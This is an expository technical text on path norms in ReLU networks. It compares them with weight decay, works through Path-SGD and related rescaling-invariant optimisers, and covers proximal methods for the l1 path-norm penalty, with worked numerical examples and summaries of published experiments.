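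The name refers to convexity in the functions. If two networks each have a mixed path norm of at most 10, we can place them side by side and halve all their output weights. The combined network computes the average of the two functions, and its norm is also at most 10. The loss is still not convex in the weights, and the problem remains hard because finding the best hidden unit to add is hard. Neyshabur and colleagues show that, under standard but unproved assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can learn this class in time polynomial in the norm.

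Replacing weight decay with the mixed path norm in a two-layer network therefore offers little benefit, at least in terms of the best solution, though training may reach that solution differently. Neyshabur and colleagues mention that additive and multiplicative measures behave rather differently during optimisation, but they call their evidence anecdotal.

The ℓ1 path norm is a different penalty because it replaces ‖w_j‖₂ with ‖w_j‖₁. Incoming weights of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a Euclidean norm of about 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.42. The ℓ1 path norm therefore favours units that use few inputs, which suits problems where most inputs are irrelevant.

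### Deeper networks

The simplest case with three layers is a chain of three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, through two hidden ReLUs. Write p for their product. The path norm is |p|. The three-term version of the same inequality gives

w₁² + w₂² + w₃² ≥ 3|p|^(2/3),

with equality when all three weights have absolute value |p|^(1/3). For p = 8, the best weights are 2, 2 and 2, and the sum of their squares is 12.

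| Product p | Path norm | Least squared weights, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |

On a single chain, the path norm and weight decay both rise with |p|, so they rank chains in the same order. They differ once a network adds several chains together. Suppose two parallel chains with products of 4 replace one chain with a product of 8. The path norm stays at 8, but the smallest possible sum of squared weights rises from 12 to 2 · 3 · 4^(2/3) ≈ 15.1, so weight decay favours the single chain.

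For d weights with product p, the lowest sum of squares is d|p|^(2/d), which follows from a more general formula in the 2015 paper. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, turned this into a method for making networks sparse. They replace each weight with a product of D factors and apply weight decay to the factors. They prove that the resulting problem has the same minima as training the original network with a penalty on the sum of |w|^(2/D). The penalty is ℓ1 when D = 2. When D is 3 or more, it is non-convex and shrinks small weights more strongly.

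The theorem identifies the minima, but whether training reaches one with the expected structure depends on the optimiser. Their experiments used four factors per weight in a small network, LeNet-300-100. A large learning rate produced a model in which 99.4% of the weights were zero. When the rate was too small, the network generalised equally well but did not become sparse.

Weight decay controls the size of a function less as depth grows. If we double the norm of one layer and then shift the scale between layers to minimise the sum of squared norms, the sum grows by a factor of 2^(2/L), where L is the number of layers. The factor is 2 for two layers, about 1.15 for ten and about 1.03 for fifty. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* makes this argument and concludes that weight decay is ineffective in deep networks, since a more complex function barely increases the penalty.

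The 2020 paper is right about size, but weight decay can limit more than size. As d grows, |p|^(2/d) approaches 1 for every nonzero p, so weight decay on a very long chain depends almost entirely on whether the chain is present (p ≠ 0).

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, proves a general version of this. As depth goes to infinity, the smallest weight decay penalty needed to compute a function converges to a kind of rank for nonlinear functions, which generalises the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Jacot also finds that too much depth is harmful, because the best solution then has a rank of about 1 even when the true rank is higher. At intermediate depths the solution recovers the true rank, and this range of depths grows with the number of data points. Weight decay in a deep network is therefore better understood as favouring functions that use few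 directions than as a weak version of the path norm.

*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) calls this least amount of weight decay the representation cost of the function. It behaves like a norm at depth two but not at greater depths, and *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) works instead with quasi-Banach spaces, in which the triangle inequality holds only up to a constant factor. The ℓ1 path norm keeps the triangle inequality at every depth if we allow any width. We can put two networks side by side and add their outputs, and the combined network's paths are those of the two networks, so its path norm is the sum of theirs.

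Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, uses a mixed path norm for deep networks, with ℓ2 over the inputs and ℓ1 over all later layers. One of Yu's reasons is that a network is a function rather than a set of parameters, so weight decay "seems too naive to be a correct foundation" for a theory. This argument is weaker than it looks, because weight decay also penalises functions through the representation cost. Convexity is a stronger reason for using the path norm. Averaging two functions never raises the path norm above the larger of their two norms, a property that does not hold in general for weight decay beyond two layers.

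The weight-decay objective of a deep network can be written in terms of short paths. *PathProx* groups the weights so that each appears only once, and penalises the product of incoming and outgoing norms at individual units. The penalty is a sum of terms that each cover only the two layers of weights connected to one unit, whereas the path norm multiplies weights all the way from input to output.

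### No reason to share hidden units

Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2015 that the path norm does not favour networks that reuse hidden units, although deep networks are supposed to benefit from reuse. For example, many later units might use one early unit that detects an edge in an image. But any function that a layered ReLU network can compute can be computed with the lowest possible path norm by a network in which each hidden unit feeds exactly one other unit, so that the connections above the inputs form a tree.

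The proof works by copying hidden units. If a hidden unit feeds three others, we can replace it with three copies that have the same incoming weights, each feeding one of the three. Every path in the old network corresponds to one path in the new network with the same product of weights, so both the function and the path norm stay the same. Working backwards from the output, we can repeat this until no hidden unit has more than one outgoing connection.

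The paper that proved the theorem says that the result "seems to defy much of the intuition and power of using deep networks". It concludes that path regularisation misses much of what one would like a penalty for deep networks to encourage, including the transfer of features between classes or tasks.

Weight decay favours sharing hidden units between outputs, but the ℓ1 path norm does not. If two outputs need the same feature, one hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1 and two outgoing weights of 1 can be rescaled to a squared Frobenius norm of 2√2 ≈ 2.83, while two separate copies need 4. The ℓ1 path norm is 2 in both cases. Weight decay favours the shared unit because its penalty for several outputs is Σ‖w_j‖₂ · ‖v_j‖₂, where v_j lists the outgoing weights of unit j, and the Euclidean norm of a vector with more than one nonzero entry is smaller than the sum of its entries' absolute values.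 *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) proves that weight decay encourages this sharing in two-layer networks, so that every output depends on the same few units.

How much the theorem matters depends on the network's width. It shows that sharing units neither lowers nor raises the path norm. The tree can need far more units than the original network, so a network of fixed size may have no room for the copies. It would then have to share units to fit the data, regardless of the penalty. The theorem matters more for arguments about infinitely wide networks, which always have room for the copies, and for anyone who hopes the penalty itself will produce reusable features.

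### Width and the comparison of penalties

Copying hidden units also shrinks the ℓ2 path norm but leaves the ℓ1 path norm unchanged. Suppose we replace each hidden unit of the small network with 100 identical copies and divide their outgoing weights by 100. The network computes the same function, but it has 100 times as many paths, each with a product 100 times smaller. The ℓ1 path norm is still 10. Each squared product is 10,000 times smaller, so the sum of the squares is 100 times smaller, and the ℓ2 path norm falls from 5.48 to 0.55. With enough copies, we can make it as small as we like. In the 2015 paper, Neyshabur and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that, in networks with three or more layers, the ℓ2 path norm cannot limit capacity unless we also limit the width.

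The table shows the effect of making k copies of every unit in a hidden layer in this way. For weight decay, the max-norm and the product of layer norms, the effect is on the lowest value over all rescalings. The last two columns give values for the small network before and after we scale A by 10, using ℓ1 norms for the max-norm and the product of layer norms.

| Penalty | Unchanged by neuron rescaling? | Cost to compute | Dependence on width | Original value | After scaling A by 10 |
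|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 path norm | Yes | One forward pass on one input | None | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ2 path norm | Yes | One forward pass on one input | Falls by √k | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| Mixed path norm (ℓ2 over inputs, ℓ1 over hidden units) | Yes | One forward pass on one input | None | 7.63 | 7.63 |
| Weight decay (squared Frobenius norm) | No | Sum over the weights | None | 20 | 511.04 |
| Max-norm | No | One pass over the weights | None with ℓ1, falls with ℓ2 | 4 | 30 |
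| Product of layer norms | No | One pass over the weights | None with ℓ1, falls with ℓ2 | 12 | 36 |

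## Training with path-normalised gradient steps

The last section compared norms as penalties, which are meant to stay small during training. The path norm can also measure the length of a training step. It then leaves the loss unchanged and affects only how far each weight moves. Path-SGD, which Neyshabur and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the path norm this way.

Adding the path norm to the loss as a penalty changes which weights are best. Path-SGD instead uses the path norm to measure the length of each training step. This does not change which weights are best, but it can change how quickly training reaches them and, when many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, which of them it finds. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018), which uses a related norm as a penalty, wrongly describes Path-SGD as adding the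 path norm to the loss.

### Gradient descent on an unbalanced network

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the derivative of the loss on a small batch of training examples with respect to each weight, then subtracts that derivative times a learning rate η from that weight. The derivatives together form the gradient.

Suppose the small network from the previous sections outputs 4 for the input (1, 1), and the correct answer is 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative for each weight is the product of the error (here 1), the number entering the weight, and the effect of the receiving unit on the output. Using η = 0.01, we take one step from the original weights and, separately, one step from the weights of the equivalent network in which we rescaled A by 10.

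| Weight | Original value | Gradient | After one step | Rescaled value | Gradient | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 10 | 0.2 | 9.998 |
| Second input to A | 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 20 | 0.2 | 19.998 |
| A to output | 2 | 3 | 1.97 | 0.2 | 30 | −0.1 |

The weights of B change in the same way in both networks. The original network now outputs 3.77, which is closer to 3. The rescaled network outputs −5.06, although it computed the same function before the step and saw the same example.

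The incoming weights of A are ten times larger after rescaling, so their steps should also be ten times larger, but their gradients are ten times smaller. Their steps are therefore 100 times too small, and by the same reasoning the outgoing weight's step is 100 times too large. A smaller learning rate would reduce the outgoing weight's step but leave the incoming weights almost unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that shrinking all the weights after each update would not help either, because the relative changes are wrong too.

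A network is balanced if each unit's incoming weight vector has roughly the same norm. Ordinary random initialisation produces balanced networks, so the unbalanced example is an extreme case.

### Deriving the update

Gradient descent makes the loss fall as much as possible while keeping the step short. Its new weights minimise

η⟨∇L(w_t), w⟩ + ½‖w − w_t‖₂²,

where w_t holds the current weights and ∇L(w_t) is the gradient. The last term measures the step by the ordinary distance between weights, which changes under rescaling. Path-SGD replaces it with the distance between path vectors:

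η⟨∇L(w_t), w⟩ + ½‖Φ(w) − Φ(w_t)‖_p².

Minimising this exactly is hard because each path product multiplies several unknown weights. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore find the best new value of each weight while holding the others fixed, then update all the weights at once.

If only the weight w_e on edge e changes, by an amount Δ, then every path through e changes its product by Δ times the product of the other weights on the path. Paths that avoid e do not change. The squared distance is therefore Δ² · γ(e), where

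γ(e) = ( Σ over paths through e of Π over the other edges e′ on the path of |w_e′|^p )^(2/p).

Setting the derivative of η(∂L/∂w_e)Δ + ½γ(e)Δ² to zero gives the update

w_e ← w_e − (η/γ(e)) · ∂L/∂w_e.

This is SGD with each step divided by a factor that depends on the other weights along the paths through e. In the small network with p = 2, only one path uses the weight 1 from the first input to A, and its other weight is 2, so γ(e) = 2² = 4. After we rescale A by 10, the other weight is 0.2 and the factor is 0.04. The gradient falls from 2 to 0.2, so the step grows from (2/4)η = 0.5η to (0.2/0.04)η = 5η, which is ten times larger, as required. With η = 0.01, both versions of the network output 3.94 after a Path-SGD step.

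### Computing the factors

A sum over paths through an edge splits into the part before the edge and the part after it. Let γ_in(v) be the running sum S(v) from the section on computation. Let γ_out(v) be the same kind of sum over the partial paths from v to the outputs, starting at 1 for every output:

γ_out(v) = Σ over u fed by v of |w(v→u)|^p · γ_out(u).

The edge e from u to v has the factor γ(e) = (γ_in(u) · γ_out(v))^(2/p). One forward pass gives γ_in for every unit, and one backward pass gives γ_out. In the small network with p = 2, γ_in is 5 at A and 10 at B, while γ_out is 4 at A and 1 at B. So γ(e) is 4 for both weights into A, 1 for both weights into B, 5 for the weight from A to the output and 10 for the weight from B to the output.

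These passes take about as long as processing one training example. If a batch of B examples takes time B · T, Path-SGD takes about (B + 1) · T, which is 1% more for a batch of 100. For p = 2 the code is short. We run the forward pass for the path norm and use automatic differentiation to differentiate the summed outputs with respect to each squared weight. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* proves that this derivative is γ(e).

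Learning rates do not carry over from SGD, because the factors can be far from 1. If a balanced network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 4,000 units and ten outputs, and its initial weights have variance 1/(number of incoming weights), its ℓ2 factors start at about 10/4,000 = 0.0025 in the first two layers of weights and about 1 in the last. At the same learning rate, Path-SGD therefore takes steps about 400 times longer than SGD's in the first two layers.

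Updating the weights independently also makes the steps too large. In a chain of d weights, each update alone changes the product as much as a gradient step on the product itself would, so together they change it about d times as much. A smaller learning rate corrects this for a single chain, but in a real network the size of the error varies from path to path.

### Proof of invariance

Suppose we rescale a hidden unit v by c, multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. Every path through an incoming weight of v also passes through one of its outgoing weights, so the factor γ for the incoming weight is divided by c², whatever the value of p. The incoming weight's gradient is divided by c, as in the table above. Path-SGD divides the gradient by γ, so the step is multiplied by c. Since the weight was also multiplied by c, the updated weight is exactly c times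 what it would have been in the original network.

For an outgoing weight, the factor is multiplied by c² and the gradient by c, so the step is divided by c. Nothing changes for the other weights, since a path through v is multiplied by both c and 1/c. The two networks are still equivalent after the step, and they stay so as long as they train on the same batches.

### The 2015 experiments

Neyshabur and colleagues compared ℓ2 Path-SGD with SGD and with AdaGrad, which divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. The four image datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 categories) and SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View). Every network had two hidden layers of 4,000 units and was trained in batches of 100 examples. They chose each learning rate from the powers of ten between 1 and 10⁻¹⁰, using 10,000 images held back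 for validation, and then trained on the full training set.

The balanced starts used ordinary random weights. The unbalanced starts used the same weights, but with 2,000 hidden units drawn at random with replacement and each rescaled by 10^c, where c was drawn from a log-normal distribution. SGD and AdaGrad did much worse from the unbalanced starts, and in many cases their errors were too high to fit on the plots. Path-SGD produced identical curves from both starts, as the proof implies.

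AdaGrad fails because it divides out the overall size of a weight's gradient, so when the weight is rescaled by c, its steps stay about the same instead of changing by a factor of c. Its steps are then wrong by a factor of c, compared with c² for SGD.

The results from balanced starts matter more in practice, since people don't deliberately start from unbalanced weights. Without dropout (switching off units at random during training, here half of them), Path-SGD often reached a given loss or error sooner, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, though SGD generalised slightly better on CIFAR-100. With dropout, Path-SGD converged much faster on every dataset except MNIST and also generalised better. Neyshabur later summarised these and the recurrent results as showing that Path-SGD generalises better than SGD, which leaves out the CIFAR-100 result.

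Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that Path-SGD generalised better because its steps led towards solutions with a low path norm. That is plausible, but they plotted the loss, training error and test error, not the path norms of the trained networks.

These networks were also weak image classifiers. All the plotted test errors on CIFAR-10 are above 35%, while the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had a test error of about 14% without regularisation. The experiments did not cover convolutional networks, deeper networks or Path-SGD combined with momentum, which keeps part of the previous step. Neyshabur and colleagues expected Path-SGD to help train very deep convolutional networks at large scale, but presented their results only as a proof of concept.

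Two later comparisons by other groups gave different results. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *G-SGD*, repeated the balanced comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that Path-SGD performed at least as well as SGD. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses each MNIST image to 30 numbers and reconstructs it. They left Path-SGD out of their plots because it performed so poorly.

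The learning rate may be the cause. Stock and colleagues list only 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 as candidates. With their initialisation and eight layers of weights, the factors by which Path-SGD divides the gradient start at about 100 for the first layer and about 3,300 for the weights into the 30-unit layer. If Path-SGD had the same three candidates, its first steps would have been about 100 to 3,300 times shorter than SGD's, even at the highest rate.

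### Letting the data into the factors

Path-SGD's factors depend only on the weights, as if every ReLU were always on and every input equally important. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015) either replaces the running sum at each unit with a measurement on real examples or mixes the two. One such measurement is the mean square of the unit's value before the ReLU.

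In the small network, the factor for the weight from A to the output is 5 under Path-SGD. The version that uses only the mean square replaces this factor with the mean square of A's output. If the training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in equal numbers, A outputs 3 and 1, and the mean square is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the two methods agree. If all the inputs are (1, 1), the mean square is 9, and the mean-square version takes a shorter step.

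The data-dependent update approximates the natural gradient, a method that measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions. The full natural gradient takes a lot of computation because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, for squared error, keeping only the diagonal of this matrix gives exactly the data-dependent update. Path-SGD is a cruder approximation whose scaling factors do not depend on the data.

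The same framework includes batch normalisation if we divide each unit's weights by the standard deviation of the unit's value instead of adjusting the steps. Training with this division is no longer rescaling-invariant, whereas the data-dependent steps are. However, the paper contains no experiments testing whether those steps train networks better.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same weights at every position. Unfolding it over a sequence of length T gives a feed-forward network in which some weights appear T times along one path. A signal that passes 100 times through a recurrent weight of 1.1 grows by a factor of about 13,800, while a weight of 0.9 shrinks it almost to nothing. Recurrent ReLU networks are therefore prone to exploding gradients.

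*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* derives a two-part Path-SGD factor for shared weights. The first part sums the usual factors over all the places where the weight occurs. The second accounts for paths that use the weight more than once. With 200 hidden units, sequences of length 20 and batches of 32, the second part requires roughly seven times as much computation as the gradient itself. Leaving it out made almost no difference in a word-prediction test, and the update is rescaling-invariant without it. The remaining experiments used only the first part.

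In the adding problem, a network reads a long list of numbers and must add the two that a second sequence marks. On sequences of 750 numbers, a plain ReLU network trained with Path-SGD reached zero error. The same kind of network trained with SGD did no better than always guessing the average, and neither did an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent design built for long sequences. On sequences of 1,000 numbers, the Path-SGD network failed as well.

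The LSTM stayed ahead on the other tasks. On MNIST digits read one pixel at a time, Path-SGD lowered the plain network's error from 7.1% to 3.1%, while the LSTM's was 1.8%. On predicting the next character of text, where lower scores are better, Path-SGD closed a little over half of the gap:

| Dataset | ReLU network | ReLU network with Path-SGD | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (bits per character) | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
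| text8 (bits per character) | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.52 |

The character experiments used Adam on the Path-SGD gradients. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its gradients. If a weight's path factor stayed constant, Adam would cancel it almost completely, so the gain presumably came from factors that changed during training. Adam's division also destroys the invariance, because it removes the factor of c that Path-SGD put into the step.

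### Steps in a basis of paths

Path products depend on one another. In the version of the small network with a second output, the four paths through A have products 2 and 4 (to the first output) and 1 and 2 (to the second). Any three of them determine the fourth, for example 4 · 1/2 = 2. In the data-dependent paper, Neyshabur and colleagues proved that a network with m weights and H hidden units generically has m − H independent directions among its path products. This version has eight weights and two hidden units, so six of its eight path products are enough to determine the other two.

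Meng and colleagues built G-SGD on this fact. They choose m − H paths, called basis paths, and run gradient descent on the product of the weights along each one. The algorithm marks some weights as a skeleton, and every path with at most one weight outside the skeleton is a basis path. It computes the ordinary gradient, converts it into derivatives with respect to the basis products, updates the products and translates the changes back into weights. H of the skeleton weights stay fixed throughout. The conversions take little computation because each weight outside the skeleton lies on only one basis path.

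They tested it on image classifiers with 34 layers, with and without skip connections, and averaged the error rates over five runs:

| Network | Dataset | SGD | G-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without skip connections | CIFAR-10 | 7.76% | 7.00% |
| Without skip connections | CIFAR-100 | 36.41% | 30.74% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 7.13% | 6.66% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 28.60% | 27.74% |

The gain is smaller for the ResNet, where G-SGD handles rescaling only inside each block. On fully connected networks, G-SGD also beat Path-SGD. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how G-SGD handles the dependence between paths.

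Their explanation of why G-SGD outperforms SGD is less convincing. They argue that the H redundant directions hinder SGD, and they show that G-SGD's advantage shrinks as networks with two hidden layers get wider and H/m falls. But for such a network with 784 inputs and ten outputs, H/m is at most about 0.25% at any width, so the redundancy was always tiny relative to the number of weights. G-SGD also depends on the choice of basis, since gradient descent follows different routes in different coordinates. Path-SGD avoids that choice by treating all paths alike.

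### Rebalancing the weights instead

Another way to deal with unbalanced weights is to keep SGD and rescale the network between steps. Equi-normalisation, the method of Stock and colleagues, rescales the network to minimise the sum of squared weights. Each cycle goes through the layers in turn and balances every hidden unit as in the previous section, so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Stock and colleagues prove that repeated cycles converge to a unique set of weights. During training they run one cycle after each SGD step and rescale the momentum in the same way.

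The experiments used ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. One of the methods compared was group normalisation, which standardises groups of units within each example and so does not depend on the batch.

| Test accuracy by batch size | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 66.20% | 68.60% | 69.20% | 69.58% |
| Batch normalisation | 68.01% | 69.38% | 70.83% | 71.37% |
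| Group normalisation | 68.94% | 68.90% | 70.69% | 70.64% |
| Equi-normalisation | 69.70% | 70.10% | 71.03% | 71.14% |

Equi-normalisation performed best at every batch size except the largest. The networks in the first and last rows had one batch-normalisation layer at the end, which made training more stable. Equi-normalisation needs skip connections with learned weights. These made the deeper ResNet-50 hard to train without batch normalisation, so the method's results on that network were unsatisfactory.

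PathCond, from *Path-conditioned training*, rescales the weights only once, before training begins. When weights follow the gradient in very small steps, the path vector moves in the direction −P∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the path products. The matrix P, called the path kernel, describes how the weights make the path products move together. Rescaling changes P but not the path vector. PathCond looks for the rescaling that brings P closest to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the path vector moves almost as if we were running gradient descent on it directly.

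P has a row for every path, so it is far too large to build. A suitable measure of closeness uses only one number per weight, which for a network without biases is the ℓ2 Path-SGD factor. Rearranging the formula shows that PathCond minimises the ratio of the arithmetic mean of these factors to their geometric mean, so it makes them as equal as possible. If all the factors were equal, SGD and Path-SGD would take the same steps, apart from a difference in learning rate.

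In the small network, the best choice is to rescale A by 0.97 and B by 0.54:

| Weight | Path-SGD factor before | After PathCond |
|---|---|---|
| Each input to A | 4 | 4.26 |
| Each input to B | 1 | 3.39 |
| A to output | 5 | 4.70 |
| B to output | 10 | 2.95 |

On fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, PathCond needed up to 1.5 times fewer epochs (passes through the training set) to reach 99% training accuracy. Equi-normalisation gave no speed-up on these networks. PathCond's calculation took between 22% and 103% as long as one epoch. Its speed-up was larger for networks whose layers differ a lot in width, and it faded at higher learning rates.

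That last finding limits the value of the speed-up. In a test with a convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.001, PathCond reached 80% test accuracy, compared with 77% for ordinary initialisation. Stock and colleagues' plain baseline had reached 88.94% with the same architecture, using learning rates of at least 0.01, momentum, and randomly cropped and flipped images. PathCond may mainly be making up for a learning rate that is too small.

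### Use in large-scale training

There is little evidence that any of these methods helps at scale. Equi-normalisation has the largest test, on ImageNet, but it rescales weights by their Euclidean norms, not by path products. Published experiments test Path-SGD only on small images and single-layer recurrent networks, and G-SGD and PathCond only on CIFAR and similar datasets. None of the papers on these methods trains a transformer, and there seems to be no report of anyone using Path-SGD to train a large language model.

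The method also suits transformers poorly because they have attention layers and non-homogeneous activations. Their usual optimisers, such as Adam, already set a separate step size for each weight. *Path-conditioned training* reports that PathCond still speeds up the training of small networks with GELU or SiLU activations. It leaves Adam, the newer optimiser Muon and transformers to future work.

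## Adding the path norm to the training loss

Path-SGD changes the training steps and leaves the loss alone. The more familiar way to use a norm is to add it to the loss, so that training minimises

L(w) + λ‖Φ(w)‖_p,

where L(w) is the average loss on the training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger values of λ favour functions with a small path norm, even if they fit the examples less well.

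### The gradient of the penalty

We get the gradient of the path norm by running the usual backward pass after the forward pass that computes the norm. For the ℓ1 norm, the derivative with respect to |w_e| is the sum, over all paths through edge e, of the absolute product of the other weights on the path. Multiplying by the sign of w_e gives the derivative with respect to w_e. Automatic differentiation does all of this, and it takes the same small amount of compute as the Path-SGD factors.

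In the small network, the weight 1 from the first input to A is on one path, whose other weight is 2, so the derivative is 2. The weight −1 from B to the output is on two paths, whose other weights are 3 and −1, so the derivative is −(3 + 1) = −4. The table adds these derivatives to the gradient of the loss from the last section, where the input was (1, 1) and the correct answer was 3.

| Weight | Value | Derivative of the loss | Derivative of the ℓ1 path norm | Total for λ = 0.1 |
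|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Second input to A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| First input to B | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Second input to B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| A to output | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| B to output | −1 | 2 | −4 | 1.6 |

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the summed loss and penalty gradients, so the penalty pushes every weight towards zero. The penalised objective is rescaling-invariant but its gradient is not, so plain gradient descent still has trouble with unbalanced weights.

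### Which norm, and how strong

The ℓ1 path norm can remove single connections, while the mixed norm that matches weight decay in two-layer networks removes whole units. Copying units shrinks the ℓ2 norm, but the squared norm is smooth. Its derivative with respect to a weight w_e is 2w_e · γ(e), where γ(e) is the Path-SGD factor. For the weight on the first input to A, the derivative is 2 · 1 · 4 = 8.

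Squaring the path norm N changes how strongly a given λ regularises more than it changes the solutions. The gradient of N² is 2N times the gradient of N, so at any stationary point, the penalty λN² has the same gradient as a penalty on N with a fixed coefficient of 2λN, where N takes its value at that point.

Depth makes λ hard to choose. Suppose the classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 500 units and ten outputs has initial weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/(number of incoming weights). Its ℓ1 path norm then starts at about 2.5 million. Even with λ = 10⁻⁵, the penalty starts at 25, while the usual classification loss for guessing among ten classes is about 2.3. In practice, people try many values of λ and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

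### Why plain gradient steps miss exact zeros

Suppose a weight would be y without the penalty, and we choose w to minimise ½(w − y)² + t|w|. The best w is zero if |y| ≤ t, and otherwise it is y moved towards zero by t. With a squared penalty tw², the best w is y/(1 + 2t), which is never zero unless y is. This is because the slope of t|w| has size t however small the weight gets, while the slope of tw² shrinks to zero with the weight.

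Gradient descent tends to overshoot zero. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 0.0005 and an outgoing weight of 2, with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01. The penalty moves the incoming weight by 0.01 · 0.1 · 2 = 0.002 per step. Ignoring the loss, the weight alternates between 0.0005 and −0.0015, so it stays small without reaching zero.

### The proximal step

Proximal gradient methods avoid this by treating the two parts of the objective separately. They first take a gradient step on the loss alone, which gives weights z. They then replace z by the weights u that minimise

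ηλ‖Φ(u)‖₁ + ½‖u − z‖₂².

This second step weighs the penalty against the distance from z and can set weights exactly to zero. The step is practical only if the minimisation is quick, but one would expect it to be hard because the path norm is not convex in the weights.

Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks*, found an exact solution for networks with one hidden layer. With one output, the problem splits into a separate problem for each hidden unit. Let x be the unit's outgoing weight after the gradient step, y_j its incoming weights, and t = ηλ. The signs never change, so we can take all the weights as positive and minimise

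½(v − x)² + ½Σ(w_j − y_j)² + t · v · Σw_j.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives w_j = max(0, y_j − tv) and v = max(0, x − tΣw_j). The incoming weights that survive must be the largest ones. If s of them survive, then

v = (x − t · (sum of the s largest y_j)) / (1 − st²).

The algorithm sorts the incoming weights and finds s by binary search. For example, if a unit has incoming weights 0.1 and 2, an outgoing weight of 2, and t = 0.1, then s = 1 gives a new outgoing weight v = (2 − 0.2)/0.99 ≈ 1.82. Each incoming weight then shrinks by tv ≈ 0.18, stopping at zero, so the large one becomes 1.82 and the small one becomes exactly zero.

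The search as printed in the paper can give the wrong answer when the best choice is to switch the unit off. With t = 0.3, unit B of the small network has x = 1 and y = (3, 1). The search returns s = 1 with v ≈ 0.11 and an objective value of about 0.99, but setting the outgoing weight to zero and leaving the others alone gives only 0.5. An implementation should compare the search result with two alternatives, setting the outgoing weight to zero and setting the incoming weights to zero.

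Latorre and colleagues also prove that a unit that stays on keeps at most 1/t² nonzero incoming weights. For images with 784 pixels, this limit is below the number of inputs only if t is above 1/28, and with η = λ = 0.01 it is 100 million.

Their convergence theorem requires a smooth loss, so they replaced the ReLU with the ELU, a similar but smooth function. The network is then no longer invariant to rescaling, but the path norm still limits how much a change in the input can change the output, because the slope of the ELU lies between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes gradients computed on the whole training set, and they knew of no guarantee that covers small batches.

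### Robustness of shallow networks

Latorre and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden units on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They tried eight learning rates and 40 non-zero values of λ between 0.00001 and 500, and trained six networks for each combination. After 20 epochs the proximal method consistently reached a lower penalised loss than plain SGD, and it produced sparse networks from early in training.

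They then searched for small pixel changes that would make the networks misclassify test images, comparing the path norm with a plain ℓ1 penalty on the weights and a cap on each layer's ℓ1 norm. All three methods could match the best error on clean images with a suitable λ. On the altered images, the plain ℓ1 penalty did much worse than the other two, and the path norm did only slightly better than the layer caps. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, the hardest of the three datasets, it was also hard to get both sparsity and accuracy with the path norm.

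This is a modest gain from a tighter bound, perhaps because capping each layer already comes close to that bound in a network with one hidden layer.

### Deeper networks

The closed form does not extend to networks with more layers, where each path multiplies more than two weights. Latorre, Bonnet and colleagues (2023), in *1-Path-Norm Regularization of Deep Neural Networks*, solve the proximal step approximately. The signs of the weights again stay fixed, and the path norm is a polynomial when the weights are non-negative. Minimising it is then a smooth problem that needs only forward and backward passes through a modified network.

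On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the path-norm penalty beat weight decay for fully connected networks. It also made training more robust to wrong labels, the only setting where the proximal method had an advantage over automatic differentiation. Latorre and colleagues also report better robustness in their poster, with a plot where the noise is in the images. For ordinary training, the proximal step therefore seems to matter less than the penalty.

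In *Hidden Synergy*, Biswas (2024) reached a similar conclusion using only automatic differentiation. The design forces the incoming weights of every unit in a hidden layer to have the same ℓ1 norm, g. The path norm is then the product of these shared norms and the sum of the output units' norms, so computing it requires no forward pass. The balanced version of the small network has this form, and its path norm is √10 · √10 = 10.

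Biswas compared this design with a conventional network on 30 tabular datasets, with 2,000 training examples each. Both networks had three hidden layers of 500 units, and the conventional one used a penalty on squared weights. The path-norm network did better on 21 datasets, by more than 0.01 on 15 of them, while the conventional network led by that much on three. However, the two networks differed in architecture as well as penalty.

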